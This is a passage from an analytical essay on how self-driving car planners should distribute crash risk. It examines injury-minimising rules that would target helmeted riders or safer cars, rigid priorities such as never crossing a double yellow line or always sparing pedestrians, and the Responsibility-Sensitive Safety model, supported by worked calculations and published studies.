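Weight complicates the choice, because a heavy target is safer for its own occupants and more dangerous for the self-driving car's. When two vehicles meet head-on and lock together, each undergoes a sudden change of speed, and that change causes much of the injury. The change for the self-driving car is

$$\Delta v_O = \frac{m_T}{m_O + m_T}\,v$$

where $m_O$ is its weight, $m_T$ is the target's weight and $v$ is the speed at which the two approach each other. Swapping the weights on top gives the target's change, and the two changes always add up to $v$. The table below is for a self-driving car of 1,500 kg and an approach speed of 20 metres per second. It assumes one person in each vehicle and an injury score equal to the square of the speed change.

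| Target | Own speed change | Target's speed change | Own injury | Target's injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 1,000 kg | 8 m/s | 12 m/s | 64 | 144 | 208 |
| Similar car, 1,500 kg | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Large SUV, 2,250 kg | 12 m/s | 8 m/s | 144 | 64 | 208 |

The planner picks the car of similar weight. The two speed changes must add up to 20, and injury rises faster than speed, so an even split gives the lowest total injury. This is a simple case of crash compatibility, which measures how much damage one type of vehicle does to another in a collision. In real crashes, compatibility also depends on the height and stiffness of the parts that meet. Goodall imagines a car that recognises the types of nearby vehicles and aims for a more compatible one. He grants that this might improve safety but calls it morally unacceptable because it unfairly targets safer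 vehicles.

Lin points out that a motorcyclist's helmet makes hardly any difference to the occupants of the car that hits them, so $O$ cancels again. If a rider without a helmet has a 50% chance of dying in the collision and a helmet cuts that by 37%, the helmeted rider's chance is 31.5%. Hitting the helmeted rider means 0.185 fewer expected deaths, so the planner will always choose that rider.

The car will hit the better-protected rider only if it has no better path. In one version of the case, from a Zócalo Public Square essay, the car can also hit the back of a truck, which would slightly injure the car's occupant and leave the truck's driver unhurt. A planner that minimised total injury would choose the truck and miss both motorcyclists.

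The rule also applies to differences between drivers, not just equipment. Goodall quotes figures from the crash researcher Leonard Evans showing that, in similar crashes, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. With good enough cameras, the planner would therefore hit the man, the younger driver and the sober driver. Choosing the sober driver has the same fault as the helmet case, since staying sober is also a precaution.

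### Cars that protect only their own occupants

If the rule counts only $O$, the injury to the self-driving car's occupants, the planner hits the small car, because that option has the lowest own-injury score in the table, 64. The small car's driver is hurt the most. Lin reaches the same result without the arithmetic, reasoning that a car that puts its occupants first should hit a Mini Cooper or a motorcycle rather than an SUV. Under the same rule, if the car has to hit one of two pedestrians, an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old, it should hit the girl because she is lighter.

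A rule that counted only $T$, the injury to other people, would send the car into the SUV. It would also make the car hit a Volvo with a reputation for safety rather than a Ford Pinto, an old model that Lin describes as prone to exploding on impact. So the planner picks a different vehicle from the same table under each of these rules.

The usual argument for putting occupants first is commercial. Goodall asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger instead of the buyer's family. The Zócalo Public Square essay adds that more people will die overall if buyers reject self-driving cars that crash less than human drivers do. This could be right, but it depends more on buyers' fears than on the danger they face. If forced choices are rare, a car that sometimes sacrifices its owner adds very little to the owner's risk, and the general reduction in crashes would easily outweigh that added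 risk.

Lin argues for the opposite priority because the owner brought the risk onto the road by using the car, and so may have a duty to absorb most of the harm. He adds that injuring other people less severely would reduce lawsuits. His argument is persuasive when the other person is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but weaker when that person is driving a car and so also brought a risk onto the road. Lin himself extends the duty only to "perhaps lighter vehicles".

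A manufacturer might also favour its own customers without announcing it. Goodall warns that a company could hide this preference in a complicated neural network, where outsiders would discover it only by analysing long-term crash trends. He therefore wants developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on open standards for crash behaviour.

Lin claims more generally that crash optimisation means targeting. Whichever priority a manufacturer adopts, a program that selects one kind of object to hit over another resembles a military targeting algorithm, and it burdens the owners of the chosen vehicles through no fault of their own. This claim is too broad. It also covers a car that swerves into a hedge to miss a child, which nobody thinks is wrong. Even among people, a rule to hit a car rather than a pedestrian seems acceptable to most, though it "targets" drivers. The word makes the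 helmet case sound sinister, but the objection has to be that the rider is chosen for having taken a precaution.

### The objection from fairness

As Goodall puts the objection, people who paid for safety become targets while people who did not are spared. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, raise a similar worry about a European Commission expert report. The report recommends that self-driving cars help even out the harm that different road users suffer relative to their time on the road. Robinson and colleagues want this to apply only in normal driving, because in an unavoidable collision it could punish people for choosing a safer way to travel.

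Someone defending the injury rule could reply that the helmeted rider still fares better in the crash than the bareheaded one would have. In the example above, the planner has to hit one of them, and the chance of death is 31.5% for the helmeted rider and 50% for the bareheaded one. A motorcyclist who didn't know whether they would be wearing a helmet that day would choose the rule, because it lowers their overall chance of death.

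Motorcyclists know whether they are wearing a helmet, because they choose. A helmet that cuts the risk of death by 37% leaves its wearer with 63% of the original risk. If a planner that targets helmeted riders gives them 10% more collisions, their risk rises to 0.63 × 1.1, or about 69% of the original. The helmet then cuts the risk by only 31%, and about a sixth of its benefit has shifted to people who ride without one.

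Lin argues that programming a car to hit the rider without a helmet instead, for being reckless, would base the decision on what people deserve rather than on harm. Being hit would also be a severe penalty for riding without a helmet, which is often legal. In 2024, only 17 US states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico required every motorcyclist to wear one, according to NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026).

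The objection seems stronger for helmets than for cars. A helmet is cheap compared with a motorcycle, so most people who ride without one have chosen to. A car with an excellent safety rating is usually fairly new, and the owner of an older car may be unable to afford one. If the planner spared the safer car and hit the other one, it would often hit the cheaper car, as the money rule does. Choosing either car by its safety rating looks unfair, and a planner that ignored the ratings would avoid that choice.

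### Would motorcyclists stop wearing helmets?

Another objection is that such a rule could discourage people from choosing safer equipment. Lin suggests that some motorcyclists might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, and that sales of brands known for safety might fall. In the Zócalo Public Square essay, a motorcyclist writes that he might leave his helmet off if cars were programmed to hit him for wearing it. If enough people did this, injuries would rise under a rule meant to reduce them.

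Whether it would be rational can be worked out. Let $c$ be the number of collisions a bareheaded rider can expect over some period with these cars on the road, and let $p$ be the chance of dying in each. A helmet cuts that chance by a share $r$, but targeting adds $t$ collisions for anyone who wears one. Going bareheaded is safer only if

$$(c+t)(1-r)\,p > c\,p$$

which simplifies to

$$\frac{t}{c} > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

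Research that NHTSA cites puts $r$ between 22% and 42%, and the current official estimate is 37%. *Calculating Lives Saved by Motorcycle Helmets* (Deutermann, 2005) bases that estimate on crashes in which two people were on the same motorcycle and at least one died. The comparison is sensible because both people were in the same crash. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Motorcycles and ATVs* still uses 37%, and the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* gives 37% for the driver and 41% for a passenger.

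| Estimate | Share of deaths a helmet prevents | Extra collisions needed before going bareheaded is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 22% | 28% |
| Current official estimate | 37% | 59% |
| High end of the range | 42% | 72% |

Targeting would have to give helmeted riders at least 59% more collisions than bareheaded riders to offset the protection of a helmet. For brain injuries, helmets prevent about 67% according to IIHS, so helmeted riders would need to have about three times as many collisions.

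NHTSA counted 3,961 helmeted motorcyclists killed in the US in 2024. If the risks to bareheaded riders stayed the same, self-driving cars that chose to hit helmeted riders would have to kill about 2,300 more of them a year before a typical one would be safer without a helmet. That is about 60% of the 3,825 motorcycle riders who died in all crashes with more than one vehicle. Each additional death would require a self-driving car that couldn't avoid a crash and could hit either a helmeted rider or a less protected one. This is very unlikely to happen thousands of times a year.

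The calculation assumes that targeted collisions are as deadly as others, that helmets work equally well in both, and that people ride the same way with or without a helmet. If targeted collisions were twice as deadly, half as many would be enough and the threshold would fall to about 29%, but they would still have to kill about 2,300 more helmeted motorcyclists a year. The calculation also assumes that a bareheaded rider is never the target, which favors the objection because a planner choosing between two bareheaded riders has to hit one of them.

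A motorcyclist who understood these numbers would therefore keep the helmet on. But people don't always decide by calculation, and bad publicity could influence them more than the real risk. Suppose one in every hundred helmeted motorcyclists stopped wearing a helmet after reading about the rule. Their risk of death would rise by 59%, causing about 23 more deaths a year. Hitting a helmeted rider instead of a bareheaded one saves at most 0.37 of a life each time, even if the bareheaded rider was certain to die. Cars following the rule would have to make more than 60 such choices a year to offset the extra deaths.

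Many motorcyclists also need little persuasion to ride without a helmet. After Florida stopped requiring helmets for riders aged 21 and over, NHTSA notes, motorcyclist deaths rose by 81%, and they rose even among younger riders, whom the law still covered. Growth in motorcycling may explain part of the increase. Still, the incentive objection is more convincing when it relies on fear than when it relies on rational self-interest.

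The same formula applies to cars. If a safer model cut its occupants' risk of dying in a collision by a hypothetical 20%, targeting would have to increase its collisions by more than 25% to make the other model safer for the buyer. The safer model also protects its owner when it slides off the road or hits a tree, and targeting by self-driving cars doesn't affect those crashes.

This does not resolve the fairness objection. A rider who is in 1% more collisions because they wear a helmet has no reason to take it off, but can still fairly complain about the extra collisions.

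### Lane position and following distance

The cases so far involve a forced choice, but a planner also distributes risk among other road users in ordinary driving, when it decides where in its lane to drive. In *Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning*, Dolgov and Urmson (2014) describe how it could do this. Google applied for a patent on their invention in May 2013 and received it (US 8,781,670) in July 2014.

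The method has four steps. The software identifies nearby objects and estimates their size, speed, position and type. It predicts when the car will be alongside each one. It then chooses how much room to leave for each object and weights that distance by importance. Finally, it adjusts the car's path to keep those distances as closely as it can. For example, if the car is about to pass between a fast motorcycle and a bridge pillar, the motorcycle gets more weight and more room, because the pillar won't move sideways.

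In another example, the car has a truck or bus on one side and a small car on the other. The software moves the path away from the truck and towards the small car. Dolgov and Urmson's reason is that trucks tend to wobble. If the reason were instead that a crash with a small car is less severe, this would be a mild form of choosing the lightest target.

The small car still bears the added risk. In Section 2's model, every extra half metre of space halves the chance of a collision. Suppose that with the self-driving car in the middle of its lane, the chance of touching the truck is 2 units and the chance of touching the small car is 1 unit. The total is lowest when the self-driving car moves 25 centimetres towards the small car, which raises the chance of touching the small car to about 1.4 units.

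| Position | Risk with truck | Risk with small car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 25 cm towards the small car | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

Total risk falls by 6%, while the small car's risk rises by 41%. Its driver only happened to be travelling next to the self-driving car. But the truck and the small car now face equal risk, which some people would call fairer. Whether it is depends partly on why the truck's risk was higher to begin with. It seems wrong for the small car to take on some of the danger if the truck's driver was weaving, but sharing the danger is easier to defend if wind was blowing the truck about. The model also treats every contact as equally bad, although a collision would probably hurt the small car's occupants more than the truck's driver.

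Elsewhere in the patent, severity affects how much room the car leaves. Motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians get more room because hitting them would have worse consequences. This protects the vulnerable rather than targeting them. However, the same principle, applied consistently, would give a small car more room than a truck because the small car is less protected. The distance to a pedestrian can be a hard constraint, while the software may reduce the distance to a guard rail or a small vehicle if it has to.

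Human drivers also edge away from trucks, and Dolgov and Urmson say the software can use rules of thumb that mimic human behaviour. But unlike human drivers, who do this inconsistently, a self-driving fleet would edge away every time. Over millions of miles, even a small shift would measurably change who gets hit.

Following distance can have the same effect. Running into the back of a truck is more dangerous for a car's occupants than running into a small car at the same speed, so a planner that minimises injury may keep a longer gap behind the truck. Small cars would then be hit from behind more often. If they belong mostly to people on lower incomes, those people bear more of the risk, even though the cost function doesn't include income or vehicle price. An engineer could avoid this by making the planner keep the same gap behind every vehicle as it does behind a truck. This would take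 up some road space and add some travel time, but may well be worth it.

### What people say they would accept

The largest experiment on crash choices is the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Players saw pairs of unavoidable crashes and chose which one a self-driving car should have. Robinson and colleagues report that it collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries. The crashes differed in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, how many there were, and their sex, age, fitness and social status. Some involved pets instead of people, and some involved pedestrians crossing illegally.

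Players had only a slight preference for the car to stay on course instead of swerving, and Robinson and colleagues found no overwhelming consensus in the results. In similar studies by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in 2016, people tended to support staying on course when it meant hitting one pedestrian, but showed little support for it when it meant hitting ten.

The variables that Robinson and colleagues list don't include helmet use or a vehicle's safety rating. The closest is whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, which also involves responsible behaviour, but breaking a traffic rule is different from not wearing protective equipment. The Moral Machine therefore can't be used to determine whether the public would accept a car that hits the helmeted rider. Goodall reasonably predicts that many people would consider it unfair, but he has no survey figures to support this.

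Robinson and colleagues argue that experiments in this area often have fundamental flaws, because the scenarios are too far from real life and participants aren't engaged enough in the choices they claim to make. They recommend using virtual reality or driving simulators instead. The Moral Machine's players also chose to take part in an online game, so the sample's large size doesn't make it representative.

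People's answers can change with the details even when the number of deaths stays the same. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker instead of five, yet most condemn a surgeon who kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. A survey on helmets might well get different answers depending on whether it described the rider as "more likely to survive" or "the one who took precautions".

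### Why not just brake?

Many engineers would reply that all of this is irrelevant because forced choices are rare, a car's sensors can't tell who is better protected, and in an emergency the car should simply brake in its lane.

A planner that swerves to hit a better-protected target could easily do more harm than one that brakes in a straight line. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for steering is unavailable for braking. The car from section 1, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop. If something blocks the road 20 metres ahead and the car brakes fully, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, with only 20% of its original energy. By comparison, choosing the helmeted rider over the bareheaded one cuts the risk of death by 37% at best.

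Even so, Robinson and colleagues point out that only braking is also a policy that someone has to defend. They ask whether it would be right to hit a child in the road when the car could have swerved into a wall. Lin adds that designers, unlike a startled driver, have time to think, so people will hold them to a higher standard. Goodall's own fallback, that the car should "brake and evade" whenever the rules conflict or the right action is uncertain, also needs defending. If the evasive path leads towards another person, the planner is again choosing whom to put in danger.

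The point about sensors is strong for helmets. Some motorcyclists wear "novelty" helmets that don't meet the federal safety standard, and NHTSA considers these essentially no safer than no helmet. In states that require every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, 82.7% wear one that meets the standard and 11.6% wear one that doesn't, according to the National Safety Council. So about one in eight helmets worn in those states offers hardly any protection. A planner that took every helmet as proof of protection would sometimes steer towards a person who was no better protected than the one it avoided. The point is weaker for vehicles because, as Lin suggests, they could one day broadcast their make and model to each other.

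It is harder to establish how rare forced choices are, and philosophers have argued over whether their rarity matters. They usually discuss these choices as trolley problems, in which a self-driving car has two options, the outcome of each is certain, and somebody is harmed either way. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) sets out four arguments for ignoring such cases and rejects them all.

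The first argument is that such dilemmas won't happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car is unlikely to face one at speeds low enough for it to make a meaningful choice, and unlikely to have enough control to choose at higher speeds. This is roughly right at low speeds. If a car can accelerate sideways as hard as it can brake, at 8 metres per second squared, it takes 0.7 seconds to move 2 metres to the side. So below about 40 km/h, it can stop in less distance than it needs to steer around something.

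At 20 metres per second, though, the car needs about 14 metres to steer around an obstacle and 25 to stop. For the 11 metres between those distances, which it covers in about half a second, it can still choose a side but can no longer stop. Real cars would have less time, because they also need to detect the obstacle and straighten out afterwards, but software can still act within it.

Keeling's own answer doesn't depend on trolley cases ever happening. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but helps physicists understand real ones. He argues against the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters by describing a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would be killed. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead, even though more people will die, because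 killing someone is worse than letting people die.

The second argument is that real crashes involve risk, whereas the outcomes in trolley cases are certain. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids consider reasoning about risk categorically different from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies that a planner dealing with risk must still assign a value to how good or bad each outcome is, and that trolley cases help to decide what should go into that value. For example, if it is wrong to choose to hit the helmeted rider when the outcomes are certain, it is hard to see why it would become acceptable when they are only probable.

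The third argument is that trolley cases assume engineers write moral rules into the car from the top down, which isn't how all driving software works. This is a fair criticism where a neural network has learned to drive from examples, but a planner with a written cost function does work that way. The fourth argument is that the choice of values is a political question, which the people affected should settle by compromise. That may be true, but before agreeing to "minimise total injury", those people would still need to know that it means hitting the rider with the helmet.

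Keeling convincingly argues that imagined crashes can expose a bad rule, as the helmet case does. But this doesn't show that engineers should spend much time programming cars to handle such crashes. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez say that trolley dilemmas are "utterly unlikely" to produce the safety improvements people expect from self-driving cars, and Keeling agrees that they won't help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm.

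### Whether any car on the road does this

The helmet and safety-rating cases are thought experiments, and neither Goodall nor Lin names a car that chooses its target this way. The closest design from industry is Dolgov and Urmson's patent, but it covers how much room a car leaves in normal driving, and a patent doesn't show that any deployed car uses the method. The damage score in Waymo's 2024 recall shows that at least one company's software has graded objects by some kind of damage, but that recall was about utility poles.

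This evidence doesn't rule out the practice, either. A single crash record would rarely reveal it, because a car that hit a helmeted motorcyclist might have chosen that rider, failed to detect them, or had no other path. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would need the car's log of the paths it considered and the score it gave each.

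## Traffic rules and priorities that allow no exception

The money rule and the injury rule both weigh one harm against another, which leads the car to hit the cheaper vehicle or the rider with the helmet. An engineer can avoid this weighing by giving the car rules that it may never break. The car could obey every traffic law, put pedestrians before everyone else, or make sure it is never at fault. These rules are easy to state, but a car that follows them literally can wait all day behind a fallen branch, swerve into a full bus, or hit someone it could have missed.

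### Never cross the double yellow line

Goodall reports an example from Lin in which a tree branch lies in a self-driving car's lane. A double yellow line, which drivers may not cross, separates the car from the oncoming lane. The oncoming lane is empty, so a reasonable person would steer over the line and around the branch, but a car programmed to follow the law has to wait until someone clears the branch.

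If the law is a hard constraint, the car can only stop and wait, as the simulated car in the first section did behind its obstacle. The line is there to prevent head-on collisions, which can't happen on an empty road, so the car is following the rule too literally.

Lawmakers could add an exception for blocked lanes, but Goodall argues that a computer would then need definitions of terms like "obstruction" and "safe", and that its perception system is never completely certain of anything. A person knows without thinking that a branch is an obstruction and a plastic bag isn't.

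Goodall's imagined lawsuit of 2034 concerns a drunk man who trips on the pavement at night and falls directly in front of a self-driving car. The car has no time to stop, but it could cross the double yellow line and hit another driverless car that it has identified as empty. A car programmed never to break the law would stay in its lane and kill him.

Few laws make an exception for an emergency as specific as this. Virginia's law does allow drivers to cross the line, "provided such movement can be made safely". Goodall takes this to mean that crossing is legal as long as the car doesn't crash. On that reading, the exception wouldn't allow the car to avoid the drunk man, because missing him means hitting the empty car. Whether other crossings are legal would also depend on whether the car crashes, which the planner can't determine in advance.

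Engineers therefore have to decide how confident the car must be that the other lane is clear. Goodall mentions 98% and 99.99% as possible levels, and suggests that the threshold might depend on what the car is trying to avoid. The calculation is short. If $q$ is the chance that the lane is not clear, $S$ the severity of the crash that would follow, and $W$ the cost of staying in lane, crossing is better when

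$$q\,S < W$$

The severities below are invented, with $S$ set at 100.

| What lies ahead | Cost of staying in lane | Confidence needed to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| Branch, with room to stop and wait | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Fallen pedestrian | 80 | 20% |

To avoid the pedestrian, the car should cross into the oncoming lane even if a head-on crash is much more likely than not. That looks reckless, partly because the crash would harm the people in the oncoming car, and a single severity scale doesn't show who is harmed. An engineer might reasonably require more than a 20% chance that the lane is clear. With a hard constraint, though, the car could not cross even if it were certain the lane was clear.

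### Traffic laws as costs

Gerdes and Thornton first consider a milder rule, under which the car must obey traffic laws unless doing so would cause a collision that a higher-ranking rule forbids. This would let the car swerve around the fallen man. In the more ordinary case of the branch, the car would still be stuck, because waiting there causes no collision.

Gerdes and Thornton propose absolute rules for avoiding collisions but would treat most traffic laws as adjustable costs, because drivers already seem to do so. People roll through four-way stops so often that Google's early cars had trouble there, because they waited for others to stop. In cities, drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked car, and they use the shoulder to pass someone waiting to turn left. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that drivers balance the law against travel time and the risk of a ticket.

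Where poor visibility makes passing dangerous, they would keep the penalty for crossing the line high and let the car use the shoulder instead, perhaps only after it has stopped. This matters for Lin's branch because road agencies often paint double yellow lines where drivers can't see far ahead. On a blind bend, the car may be unable to confirm that nothing is coming, so waiting could be the right decision.

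There are good reasons not to let manufacturers set these costs, and Gerdes and Thornton themselves find the idea of robots that systematically bend the law "somewhat unsettling". Suppose a company based the cost on expected fines. If the fine for crossing the line is $200 and police catch one offender in a hundred, the expected fine is $2 per crossing. The US Department of Transportation values lost time at $26.44 an hour, so $2 equals about four and a half minutes, and the car would break the law whenever doing so saved a single passenger five minutes. The lawmakers who set the fine meant to stop drivers from crossing, and they expected fear of a head-on crash to deter them more than the fine would.

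Crossing the line saves the passenger five minutes but puts some of the extra risk on people in the oncoming lane. Goodall argues that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, and gives the example of crossing a yellow line to give a cyclist more room. A human driver who misjudges this endangers the people on one road, but a badly chosen penalty for crossing the line would affect every car in the fleet. Outsiders would also find a bad penalty hard to detect, whereas anyone can see whether a car has crossed a line.

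Gerdes later worked on the problem with Ford, whose policy is to always follow the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he looks for the answer in the social contract among drivers, as set out in traffic laws and court interpretations of them. If courts decide which violations are acceptable, the manufacturer no longer has to choose how heavily to weigh each one.

The objection to weighing traffic rules against other goals is strongest when the car trades other people's safety for its passenger's time. It is much weaker when the car edges around a branch on a straight, empty road. Gerdes and Thornton's absolute rule against collisions is meant to separate these cases, but it can rule out only the collisions that the car predicts. If the car fails to detect an oncoming motorcycle, it will assign only a small penalty to crossing the center line.

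### Avoid pedestrians at all costs

The second kind of absolute rule ranks the people and things the car could hit. The simplest version requires the car to avoid pedestrians whatever the consequences for anyone else. Goodall tests this rule with a hypothetical case in a two-lane tunnel. A pedestrian suddenly appears, and the car can't stop in time. The rule makes the car swerve into the path of an oncoming bus full of passengers, because that is the only way to miss the pedestrian.

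Suppose, with invented figures, that the pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying if the car brakes in its lane. If the car hits the bus instead, each of the 30 bus passengers has a 4% chance of dying and the car's one occupant has a 50% chance. Braking would then cause 0.9 expected deaths, and hitting the bus would cause 1.7. Under the rule, the car hits the bus, and it would still do so if that crash were expected to cause 17 deaths.

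A strong preference for pedestrians is still reasonable, since they have no protection and create little danger. If an engineer counted a pedestrian's death as 1.5 deaths, the first path would score 1.35 and the car would stay in its lane. If it counted as two deaths, the path would score 1.8 and the car would swerve. The right weight is debatable, but any finite weight limits the harm the car will do to others to spare one pedestrian.

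Gerdes and Thornton propose a longer order of priorities, modelled on Asimov's laws. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is necessary to obey the first rule, and it should not hit any other object unless that is necessary to obey the first two.

This order gives the right answer for the drunk man in the road, because the car would hit the empty vehicle to miss him, but the wrong answer in the tunnel. Both cases involve a choice between a pedestrian and a vehicle, and the order doesn't distinguish empty vehicles from occupied ones. The lower ranks have a similar problem, since a car that puts vehicles above objects would hit a concrete pillar at speed to avoid gently bumping the car in front, even though hitting the pillar could kill its passenger.

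A rule based only on the probability of a collision leads to an even stranger result. Suppose another vehicle is about to cross the car's path. If the car brakes, it will certainly hit the vehicle, but gently. If it accelerates, it has a 1% chance of getting past first and a 99% chance of a violent crash. The rule would make the car accelerate, because that slightly lowers the probability of a collision.

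| Action | Chance of collision | Severity | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Accelerate | 99% | 20 | 19.8 |

The rule requires the car to accelerate because that has the lower chance of collision, even though the expected harm is almost twenty times as high. On these figures, accelerating makes sense only if the chance of escape is above 95%, since a 5% chance of a harm of 20 is an expected harm of 1. The rule requires it for any chance of escape above zero.

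A planner that followed the priority order strictly would have the same trouble with tiny risks. Suppose one path has a 0.10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and no chance of hitting a vehicle, while another has a 0.09% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 50% chance of hitting a vehicle. The planner would choose the second path because it compares vehicle risks only when the pedestrian risks are exactly equal. Estimates calculated to several decimal places are almost never equal, so the lower-priority rules would rarely affect the choice when a pedestrian is anywhere nearby.

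The obvious fix, treating small differences as ties, can give the planner circular preferences, so that it prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen if it ignores differences in pedestrian risk of less than one percentage point and decides those cases by the risk to vehicles.

| Path | Pedestrian risk | Vehicle risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 30% |
| B | 0.8% | 20% |
| C | 1.6% | 10% |

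The planner ranks B above A and C above B, because it treats the pedestrian risks in each pair as equal. But it also ranks A above C, because their pedestrian risks differ by 1.6 points, so every path ranks below another.

Gerdes and Thornton's design is less rigid than the wording of their rules. They enforce the order of priority through soft constraints, so their planner could accept a slight breach of one rule to avoid a serious breach of another. Whether it would accelerate in the example depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty that grew with the speed of impact would make the car brake. The car can measure its own speed and estimate the other vehicle's, so this change doesn't depend on guessing who is inside.

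They chose simple categories partly because sensors could already recognise them, and they suggest that society might accept some worse outcomes in return for cars that clearly respect human life. That defence is partly convincing in the tunnel case, where people would at least understand why the car spared the pedestrian. It doesn't work for the accelerating car, because nobody would value the clarity of a rule that turns a bump into a serious crash.

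A car also can't use an order of categories to choose between two paths that would each hit something in the same category, such as a pedestrian. Gurney raises this problem for Asimov's laws, asking what a car that followed them would do when an accident is unavoidable and someone must be harmed. With penalties, the car will still act, but the order doesn't determine whom it hits.

### Never be at fault

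Designers could also program a car to avoid being at fault. Gerdes and Thornton come close to this when they make the car responsible only for not initiating a collision, rather than for preventing harm. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance developer then owned by Intel, expressed a similar idea mathematically. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calls the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

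No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, so "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" instead promises that the car will never cause one and will compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The promise is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

RSS has five informal rules. A car should not hit the one in front or cut in recklessly. It should yield when necessary, even if it has the right of way, and take care where its view is limited. Finally, it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

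The first rule requires a safe following distance. The calculation assumes the worst within fixed limits. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows, while the car behind first accelerates for its whole response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

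Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

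For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared and a $b_{\min}$ of 5.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| No limit | 54 m |

If the model sets no limit, $b_{\max}$, on how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set such limits. A low $b_{\max}$ lets cars drive close together but makes it more likely that someone will brake harder than the model assumes.

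Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are closer than these distances both lengthwise and sideways. If they were side by side and drifted too close, each must stop moving towards the other. If one was behind the other and the gap became too short, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. A car that fails to make its proper response is responsible for any crash that follows.

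This is more careful than always blaming the car behind. Under the model, the front car can be responsible if it rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it or suddenly reverses towards a parking space. A car with a green light must still stop for a vehicle stuck in the intersection if it has room to do so.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone responds properly. A crash can only follow a dangerous situation, and the proper responses end every such situation before the cars touch. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this with theorem-proving software, but only for motion along the direction of travel, which includes braking and following distance but not sideways movement.

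The duty to evade applies when another driver doesn't respond properly. The RSS car must then look for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, assuming that the other car carries on as it is. The manoeuvre must stay within set limits on braking, acceleration and steering, and respect the RSS car's duties to everyone else nearby. The car must make such a manoeuvre if one exists; otherwise, it only has to make its ordinary proper response.

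### Avoidable crashes that are nobody's fault

A car that did only what RSS requires could still let an avoidable crash happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, describe one such crash. A car follows another on a highway at the distance RSS requires. The leading car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stopped vehicle, and traffic alongside prevents the follower from swerving too. The follower hits the stopped vehicle, but under RSS it isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a safe distance.

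A following car that always kept its full stopping distance would have avoided the crash. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, that distance is 45 metres even with no response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because highway drivers commonly keep much less. They may be right, since long gaps take up road space and make it easier for other cars to cut in, but rejecting the requirement means accepting the crash.

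In another of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and it "is not responsible" if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. At 40 km/h, it stops with almost 2 metres to spare. A careful driver who saw the pedestrian looking at a phone might slow down, but a car programmed only to avoid blame would not need to.

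The limit on braking can make a car hit someone it could have avoided. A car must never brake harder than $b_{\max}$, because the driver behind relies on that limit. Suppose regulators set it at 8 m/s², the car's brakes can manage 10 m/s², and a child runs out 17 metres ahead while another car follows closely. At 50 km/h, with the same response time, the car would stop just short of the child if it braked at full power. Within the limit, it would hit the child at about 20 km/h. If it brakes harder and the car behind hits it, then under the model the car that saved the child is responsible for that crash. Regulators could avoid this by setting the limit at the hardest braking any car can manage, but then every car would have to leave a longer gap.

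The duty to evade doesn't protect the drunk man on the road with the double yellow line either. It ends where avoiding one accident would cause another, and the self-driving car can miss him only by hitting the empty car. The rule treats the two accidents as equal, although one kills a man and the other dents an empty vehicle.

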